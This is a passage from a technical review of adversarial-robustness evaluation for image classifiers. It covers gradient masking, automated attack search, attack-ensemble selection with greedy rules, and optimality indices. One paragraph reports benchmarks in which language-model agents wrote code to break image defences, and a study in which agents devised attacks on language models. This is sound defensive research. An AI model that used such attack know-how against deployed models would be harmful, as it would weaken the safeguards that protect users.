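The suite did much worse when the classifier behind the front end was adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy on 500 images at 8/255. The transfer attack in the last column is described below.

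| Budget used to train the classifier | Unaltered images | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | All of AutoAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |

In the first row, FAB and the two versions of APGD together broke fewer than 3% of the images. Square Attack broke more than half of the images, but the suite still missed adversarial examples for at least 25.8% of the sample, or about three in ten of the images now known to be vulnerable.

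The transfer attack runs APGD on the classifier alone, without the front end, and then gives the finished image to the whole network. This works because the front end hardly alters the image, so whatever fools the classifier usually fools the combination as well. The front end can still change the gradients greatly. For example, the function t + 0.001 · sin(10,000t) never differs from t by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign almost half the time. An attack that follows this slope will often move the wrong way, and treating the function as t avoids this. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults, found none and attributed the result to gradient masking, but they did not establish why this kind of training produces it.

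Choosing at random among three such networks also defeated Square Attack, because an apparent improvement could come from a switch of network rather than from the attack's change to the input. Accuracy was 90.8% under the gradient attacks and Square Attack together, and 18.2% under the transfer attack. AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers contains only gradient attacks, so anyone who used the recommended version would not have run Square Attack.

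### Searching for an attack automatically

The tailored attacks against these defences mostly combine known techniques. An expert removes a troublesome layer, replaces its gradient, picks another loss or changes the search method. Yao and colleagues wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that tries such combinations automatically. It can choose from eight attack algorithms and five families of loss, and can vary the number of steps, the restarts and the target classes. It can also delete a layer whose input and output have the same size, or replace the layer's gradient with that of a simpler function. The program uses the altered network only to propose images and counts a success only if the original network misclassifies the image, so the result remains a valid lower bound on the worst-case error.

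The search first tries the changes to the network one at a time. It then tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. To choose the second and third attacks, it starts again each time using only the images that survived the earlier ones, so a candidate gets no credit for images that are already broken.

The search found significantly more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences. Yao and colleagues report that it lowered robust accuracy on those ten by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The table shows the two largest differences and four other results.

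| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Search | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz, rejects unconfident answers | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% | 50.77 |
| Xiao, k-winners with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | 47.21 |
| Guo, transforms the image first | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | 10.16 |
| Hu, detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | 3.18 |
| Gowal, adversarial training | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% | 0.01 |
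| Zhang and Wang, adversarial training | 8/255 | 36.74% | 37.11% | −0.37 |

The two largest gains need qualification. Only confident errors count against the network from Stutz's group, and AutoAttack does not look for them. Stutz and colleagues had already reduced the network's accuracy to 31.6% with their own attacks, so AutoAttack's figure of 77.64% would have misled few readers of their paper. On the k-winners network, the search at its normal time limit left accuracy at 63.56%, only slightly lower than AutoAttack did. It lowered accuracy to 17.70% only when each attack was allowed 30 seconds per image. The resulting attack ran for 2,280 minutes, about fifteen times as long as AutoAttack, and finding it took another 1,548 minutes. AutoAttack might also have done better with that much computation, though more steps along misleading gradients would probably not have closed most of the gap.

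The search changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.08 points on five leading networks defended by a form of adversarial training. All the attacks it found for these networks were variations of APGD. This agreement is some evidence that AutoAttack was already close to the best this family of methods can do, but similar attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. The search also did slightly worse than AutoAttack on the network by Zhang and Wang, even though it could use all of AutoAttack's components.

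### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences, and AutoAttack could not be applied directly to many of them, such as the detectors. They also stated an informal "no-free-lunch" principle that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

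Their own findings also support the other side, because they broke the thirteen defences without new techniques and blamed the failed evaluations on how researchers had applied existing ones. Yao and colleagues automated the choice and combination of existing techniques. Against the network from Stutz's group, their program left 26.87%, better than the 31.6% left by the attacks the network's designers had written by hand. It did worse than the human experts on Hu's detector, leaving 3.07% where the tailored attack had left none. For the k-winners network, Yao and colleagues removed the method that had produced the 0.16% result from the program's options, and the program found a different attack that left 2.31%. They concluded that a program could take over much of the trial and error, but that inventing a truly new kind of attack could not yet be fully automated in 2021.

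Language models can write new attack code, so they are not limited to a list of attack components. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on such models the code for 51 implementations of published image defences, with 1,000 images to attack for each. They counted a defence as broken if an agent cut its accuracy to less than half the original level. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. On 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, and one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13.

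Most of the failures on real defences came before the main attack. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run on an image, obtained usable gradients for 22, and got a one-step attack to work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. The agent also never found the remedy when a defence's gradients pointed the wrong way, which is the central difficulty of this field.

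These were models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. An attack can also succeed on the benchmark while falling far short of finding the true worst-case error. If a defence has 90% accuracy on unaltered images and an agent reduces it to 44%, the defence counts as broken, even if every image is vulnerable and the agent has missed almost half of them.

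The no-free-lunch principle applies to any attack, whoever designs it, so it does not settle the dispute. An expert who broke a defence by hand may also have missed vulnerable examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied to Tramèr and colleagues, and all twelve accepted that the new attacks worked. But nobody has shown that those attacks found every vulnerable example on the networks that kept some accuracy.

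### Warning signs

Accuracy above zero at a very large budget can show that an attack has missed adversarial examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 1, an attacker can replace the image with any other. Unless the classifier gives the same answer to everything, a misclassified input exists for every test image and the worst-case error is 100%. Boytsov and colleagues found that their front-end networks kept some accuracy under attack even at this budget.

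A similar check works at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier then gives every image the same answer. With ten equally common classes, that answer is right for 10% of the images, so the true robust accuracy cannot be higher. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% at this budget for an ensemble of networks that vote using an error-correcting code, so their attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least about 30% of the images. They had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a numerically unstable series of exponentials and logarithms. After they bypassed it and added restarts and targeted attacks, the accuracy at 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to below 5%.

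Comparing attacks can give other signs. An attack that can use gradients has more information than one that can only query the network, so it should normally do better. On three conventionally trained robust networks, Boytsov and colleagues found that PGD with true gradients left accuracies of 42%, 53% and 52%, while a version that estimated gradients from queries left 53%, 62% and 65%. With the front end, the query-based version left the lower accuracies. AutoAttack's warning uses the same idea. Its threshold is a 0.2-point reduction by Square Attack, and the reduction in the first row of the front-end table is 51 points.

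Tramèr and colleagues also became suspicious when an attack designed for a defence did no better than one that ignored it, or when two losses that usually give similar results gave very different ones. In the paper on Hu's detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with the margin loss. The code had omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Cross-entropy gradients can be as small as 0.00001 when a network is confident, so without that step the attack barely changed the input.

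These comparisons can show that one attack is weak even if the suite as a whole is not. On an MNIST network that Zhang's group trained for verification, accuracy was 94.88% under the best gradient attack, 93.97% under Square Attack and 93.96% under the full suite. A verifier had proved that the true worst-case accuracy is at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed at most 64 of the 10,000 images. Square Attack succeeded on 91 more images than the best gradient attack, which made up most of the gradient attack's shortfall.

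A suite can also pass every check and still miss vulnerable examples. Reaching 100% error at an unlimited budget shows that the attacks can find errors when they are everywhere, but it is not evidence that the attacks can find an isolated error within 8/255. When query-based and gradient attacks agree, both may be close to the true error or, as with MeanSparse, both may miss the same images.

The most careful of the thirteen evaluations missed many adversarial examples. Yin's group trained a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples, and the classifier chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The design was simple, the gradients looked sound, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The published attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes but ignored the true class's score. If the true class scores 3 and the best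 wrong class scores 1, adding 2 to both raises the attack's loss without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked each wrong class in turn, with a loss that also lowered the competing scores, and reduced the accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues then applied the usual checks to their own attacks on this defence. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered the accuracy by only one more point. They thought a much larger reduction was unlikely, but acknowledged that without a proof their evaluation was only empirical.

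## Attack frontiers, 2024 to 2026: choosing a suite under a compute budget

Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for every defence they tested, but few evaluators can do that. Most have to choose from dozens of published attacks, each with its own settings for steps, restarts and target classes, and running them all usually takes too much compute. Researchers have therefore begun to treat the choice as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find a suite that uses limited compute and comes as close as possible to the error a much larger pool of attacks would find.

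### The empirical frontier

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A program wrapped around the network counted the queries and recorded the misclassified image closest to the original, because some attacks return their last image instead of their best. Once the queries ran out, the program gave the attack correct predictions and zero gradients, which ended the search without changing the attack's code.

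For each image, Cinà and colleagues then recorded the length of the shortest successful perturbation found by any attack in the pool. These distances make up the empirical frontier. The share of images whose frontier distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy under the whole pool at budget ε, so the frontier gives the pool's bundled error at every budget. To add an attack, a researcher only has to run it and update the distance for each image where it found a shorter one.

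An optimality index measures how close a single attack comes to the frontier. Let c be the accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the whole pool reduces accuracy to zero. For any attack, plot robust accuracy against the budget and take the area under the curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

index = ( c · ε₀ − area for the attack ) / ( c · ε₀ − area for the frontier )

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of c · ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100%.

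The areas reduce to simple sums. A correctly classified image for which the attack finds the distance D adds ε₀ − D to the top of the fraction, or nothing if D is larger than ε₀. (The number of images cancels out.) Suppose two attacks find these distances, in brightness steps, for four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Sum of 8 − D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12 | 92% |
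| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 77% |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 13 | 100% |

A suite of both attacks scores 100%. Attack A's poor result on image 4 doesn't lower its score, because the calculation stops at ε₀ = 8. If we add a fifth image for which both attacks find a distance of 28, ε₀ rises to 28 and the sums rise to 90, 90 and 93, so both attacks score 96.8%. This one very robust image raises both scores and removes the difference between them. The same index value can therefore correspond to errors of different sizes on different networks.

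No attack averaged 100% over the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, the best averages were 97.6% for ℓ∞ changes and 93.2% for ℓ1 changes, which are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An attack's implementation could matter more than its algorithm. For ℓ1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but a library version that made five random starts instead of one scored about 26%. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% for ℓ∞ with cross-entropy, while another library's version scored 97.0% with the DLR loss.

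### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

The builder of a suite must divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. This is hard even if every attack uses the same number of queries and only one perturbation budget matters. The task is then to choose the k attacks that together break the most images, which is the maximum coverage problem. No fast algorithm for it can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result unless P = NP.

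A new attack adds to the bundled error only the images that it breaks and the suite does not. As other attacks join the suite, that group of images can shrink but never grow, so the new attack's contribution can never increase. The same is true of the index as long as the frontier is fixed. A new attack gains on an image only by finding a shorter distance than the suite's best so far, and the shorter that best distance is, the less the attack can gain.

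These diminishing returns justify a greedy rule, which repeatedly adds the attack with the largest gain per added query. The following example uses 100 images, and the last two columns give the number of new images broken at each step.

| Attack | Steps | Images broken | At the start | After adding P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1–30 | 0.30 | – |
| R | 400 | 11–70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| S | 100 | 1–20 and 71–75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

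The greedy rule adds P, then R. Attack S looked better than R at the start, but P already breaks 20 of the 25 images that S breaks. With a limit of 500 steps, the resulting suite breaks 70 images. The best suite is R and S, which takes the same 500 steps and breaks 75. The greedy rule doesn't find this suite because P is the best first choice, even though P adds only 10 images to those that R breaks, while S adds 15.

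### The guarantee for AutoAE

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) proved a limit on how far such a rule can fall short in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their program, AutoAE, works at one perturbation budget and chooses which attacks to run and for how many steps. A finished suite of T total steps breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best suite of T steps from the same pool.

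The proof follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best suite breaks 75 images and the greedy suite has so far broken 30, leaving a gap of 45. Adding every attack in the best suite would close the gap and take T steps, so at least one of those attacks must gain at least 45/T images per step. The greedy rule picks an attack that gains at least as many per step. Adding an attack that takes t steps therefore closes at least t/T of the remaining gap, and after T steps at most 1/e of the original gap is left.

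The theorem covers only the network and images used to build the suite, with every attack's random seed fixed. It compares the suite only with other suites from the same pool of attacks, so it gives no bound on the true worst-case error. If the best suite from the pool breaks 50% of the images and the true error is 90%, the theorem guarantees a bundled error of at least 31.6%.

The comparison also uses the number of steps the suite used, which may be far below the limit. AutoAE stops as soon as the attack with the highest gain per step no longer fits. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, one attack breaks two images in 10 steps, and another breaks 90 images but needs all 1,000. AutoAE adds the short attack first, because it breaks 0.2 images per step and the long one breaks 0.09. The long attack then no longer fits, so AutoAE stops at two images. The theorem still holds, because no suite of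 10 steps would have done better.

A further theorem bounds the average number of steps needed to break an image at four times the minimum when the total number of steps is unlimited. This average, as defined, is infinite if any image survives, as some normally do on a robust network, so the bound is useful only after the evaluator removes the images that no attack in the pool breaks.

The suites did much better in practice than the guarantee requires. Liu and colleagues built one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network for each norm. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 defences from the RobustBench leaderboard and lowered the best-known accuracy for 29 of them. Most improvements were tiny. On the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, all but one of the improvements were below 0.1 points. The largest improvement lowered the accuracy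 of an ℓ2 network by Rice, Wong and Kolter from 67.68% to 64.40%.

Liu and colleagues also built a suite for the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time, from Rebuffi's group, and reported an accuracy of 46.3% under its attacks. That is 20 points below the result of their general suite, although the attacks in both suites came from the same pool. The leaderboard's best-known accuracy for this network was still 66.56% in April 2026, so the lower figure needs independent confirmation.

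### Thirty defences in July 2026

A suite built for one perturbation budget may perform poorly at another. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, therefore applies the greedy rule to the optimality index, which covers all budgets up to ε₀. The study used 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, with 1,000 examples for each. It built the suites on 17 of the networks and kept the other 13 for testing.

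All the attacks in the pool search for the shortest successful perturbation. One of them, APGDmin, is a new version of APGD that shrinks the allowed distance after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The pool includes an ordinary run of each attack, targeted runs at the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries. For ℓ∞ there are 60 runs, if the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGDmin count separately, so the full pool uses up to 60,000 queries per image. The study's suites use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and each extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later.

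At each stage, the rule compares the gain in the average index over the 17 networks with the number of added queries. *Adversarial Frontiers* presents this as a heuristic and proves no guarantee. The theorem for AutoAE does not apply directly, because restarts become available only after the ordinary run of the same attack, and a targeted run can't receive more queries than the run targeting the next more likely class. A useful restart may thus require an ordinary run that adds little by itself, and a rule that considers one addition at a time may never select that run.

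The table compares the 12,000-query suites with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The last column uses a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset, which for ℓ∞ is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Norm | Index of the suite | Index of AutoAttack | Networks where the suite's index was at least as high | Networks where accuracy under the suite was at least as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
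| ℓ1 | 98.31–99.22% | 96.26–99.22% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.42–99.95% | 93.67–99.99% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.12–99.87% | 98.29–99.65% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

For ℓ2, the suites were clearly better. They lowered accuracy at the fixed budget by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and by 4.8 points more on one ImageNet network. For ℓ∞, the norm researchers test most often, the result depends on the measure. The suite had the higher index on most networks, but AutoAttack found more errors at the fixed budget on eight of the 13. This is partly because AutoAttack searches for any error within one budget, while the greedy rule rewards short distances everywhere.

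The comparison of indices may also be slightly unfair to AutoAttack. AutoAttack produces no distances, so *Adversarial Frontiers* estimated its robustness curve by running it at ten perturbation budgets and joining the results with straight lines. Where the curve flattens out towards large budgets, these lines lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The accuracies at the fixed budget don't have this problem.

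Adding queries had diminishing returns. For ℓ1, the average index on the held-out networks rose from 97.83% to 98.61% with the second 4,000 queries and to 98.94% with the third. For ℓ∞, it was already 99.29% with the suite that used the fewest queries and reached 99.57% with the one that used the most.

The ℓ∞ suite used its 12,000 queries on three algorithms, one of them with two losses. FMN (fast minimum-norm) shrinks and expands the distance limit, as APGDmin does. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjusts the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing a misclassification during the search.

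| Attack | Ordinary run | Restarts | Targeted runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1,000 | – | – | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 800 | 2,700 | – | 3,500 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 700 | 2,400 | 100 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin, DLR | 700 | 3,600 | – | 4,300 |

Nearly three quarters of the queries went to random restarts and fewer than 1% to targeted runs. AutoAttack, by contrast, targets nine classes with both APGD and FAB. The greedy rule may undervalue targeting because each class adds little until the search reaches one where the attack succeeds, which could help explain AutoAttack's lead at the fixed ℓ∞ budgets.

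AutoAttack stayed ahead on both measures on an ImageNet network that Engstrom's group had adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes. Its index was 99.55%, compared with 98.88%, 99.06% and 99.37% for the three suites. At 4/255, accuracy was 32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the largest suite, so AutoAttack broke at least nine of the 1,000 images that the suite did not. AutoAttack used an average of 3,244 queries per image, about a quarter of the suite's 12,000, because it stops once it has broken an image. But those queries cover only one perturbation budget, while the suite's produce the whole curve.

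*Adversarial Frontiers* also proposes a way to reject a weak defence early. If its accuracy under the 4,000-query suite is already lower at every budget than an established defence's accuracy under the 12,000-query suite, the evaluator can stop, because more queries cannot raise the new defence's accuracy. This correctly predicts which defence will have the higher measured accuracy after a full evaluation. Both measured accuracies are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so the comparison does not prove that the established defence is more robust, although *Adversarial Frontiers* draws that conclusion in its example. A proof would need a lower bound on the established defence's accuracy, such as its certified accuracy.

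### What an index of 99% means

The index measures how close a suite's distances are to the frontier distances, so a score of 99% does not mean that the suite finds 99% of the vulnerable examples. Suppose a network classifies every unaltered image correctly and the frontier distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Then ε₀ is 0.1, and the average of ε₀ − D along the frontier is 0.05. A suite scores 99% if its distances exceed the frontier distances by 0.0005, which is 1% of that average.

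If every distance the suite returns is about 0.0005 too long, the suite misses about 0.5% of the images at any budget. But suppose its distances are exact except for the tenth of the images with frontier distances between 0.02 and 0.03, for which it always returns a distance just above 0.03. Those distances are 0.005 too long on average, so the average error over all images is again 0.0005 and the index is again 99%. At a budget of 0.03, however, the pool breaks 30% of the images and the suite breaks only 20%, missing a third of the images that the pool broke.

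Errors that the whole pool misses do not affect the index. Suppose the true distances on the same network are evenly spread between 0 and 0.05, and every distance the pool finds is twice the true one. A suite that matches the pool on every image scores 100%. At a budget of 0.03, its bundled error is 30% but the true worst-case error is 60%, so it misses half of the vulnerable examples. Adding an attack that finds the true distances to the pool would lower the suite's index from 100% to 50%, although the suite's own results would not change.

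By this measure, Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven attacks would also score 100% against itself, even though the distances it found on MNIST were 4% longer than the exact ones. On large networks there are no exact distances to reveal such an error, so a high index may simply mean that the pool is weak.

Many attacks are available to enlarge a pool. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) split known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. But on a network with misleading gradients, a much smaller pool that includes a verifier or a random search could still give a lower frontier.

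### Whether the results carry over to unusual defences

The suites scored almost as well on the held-out networks as on the 17 training networks used to build them. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points for every norm and query limit, so the greedy rule had not simply fitted the training networks. However, the held-out networks closely resemble the training networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* lists all 30 as adversarially trained, and nine of the 13 held-out networks come from the same papers or libraries as training networks.

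For all three norms in the table, the lowest scores on held-out networks were on an ImageNet network from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), where the suite's index was 98.31% for ℓ1, 98.42% for ℓ2 and 99.12% for ℓ∞. The drop is mild, since the suites still beat AutoAttack's index on this network. The paper's method makes a network robust by penalising large loss gradients on unaltered images, without adversarial examples. This unusual training might explain the drop, but some adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored nearly as low, and the possible causes cannot be separated using a single network.

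One network in the training group came from the confidence-calibrated defence by Stutz and colleagues, which is unusual because it relies on rejecting answers with low confidence. The study did not test this feature, because its index counts every misclassification, confident or not. Measured this way, the network's accuracy was 0% under every suite at the fixed ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. A suite for the complete defence would have to look for the smallest change that causes a confident error.

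*AttackBench* shows how much an attack's value can depend on the type of defence. One of its CIFAR-10 networks uses k-winners-take-all, the layer that makes scores jump. The table gives the index of five ℓ2 attacks on that network and two others. ALMA and DDN also search for short perturbations, and PDGD is closely related to PDPGD.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | k-winners |
|---|---|---|---|
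| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | 37.6% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| PDGD | 97.9% | 96.8% | 84.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| APGD with DLR | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

All five attacks score above 95% on the first two networks, and ALMA does best. Those results would give an evaluator little reason to prefer APGD, but it is the only one of the five that stays close to the frontier on the k-winners network. The 12,000-query ℓ2 suite of July 2026 gives 6,100 queries to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to APGDmin. Because it includes APGDmin, the suite would probably not fail completely on a network like the k-winners one, but much of its computation could be wasted.

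Even the 95.8% is only a comparison with other attacks, nearly all of which follow gradients. These attacks tend to fail together on k-winners networks, so the frontier may be far above the true distances for those networks. Similarly, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that the leading attacks of the time substantially overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences, which combine several networks trained so that an attack on one rarely works on the others.

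*Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool, which contains only white-box gradient attacks, does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or include steps without usable gradients. The method could accept black-box attacks, because it needs only a distance for each image and a common measure of compute. A stricter test of whether the suites carry over to new defences would hold out whole types of defence. For example, researchers could build a suite on adversarially trained networks alone, test it on k-winners networks, ensembles and denoising front ends, and compare it with a frontier that includes attacks designed for each.
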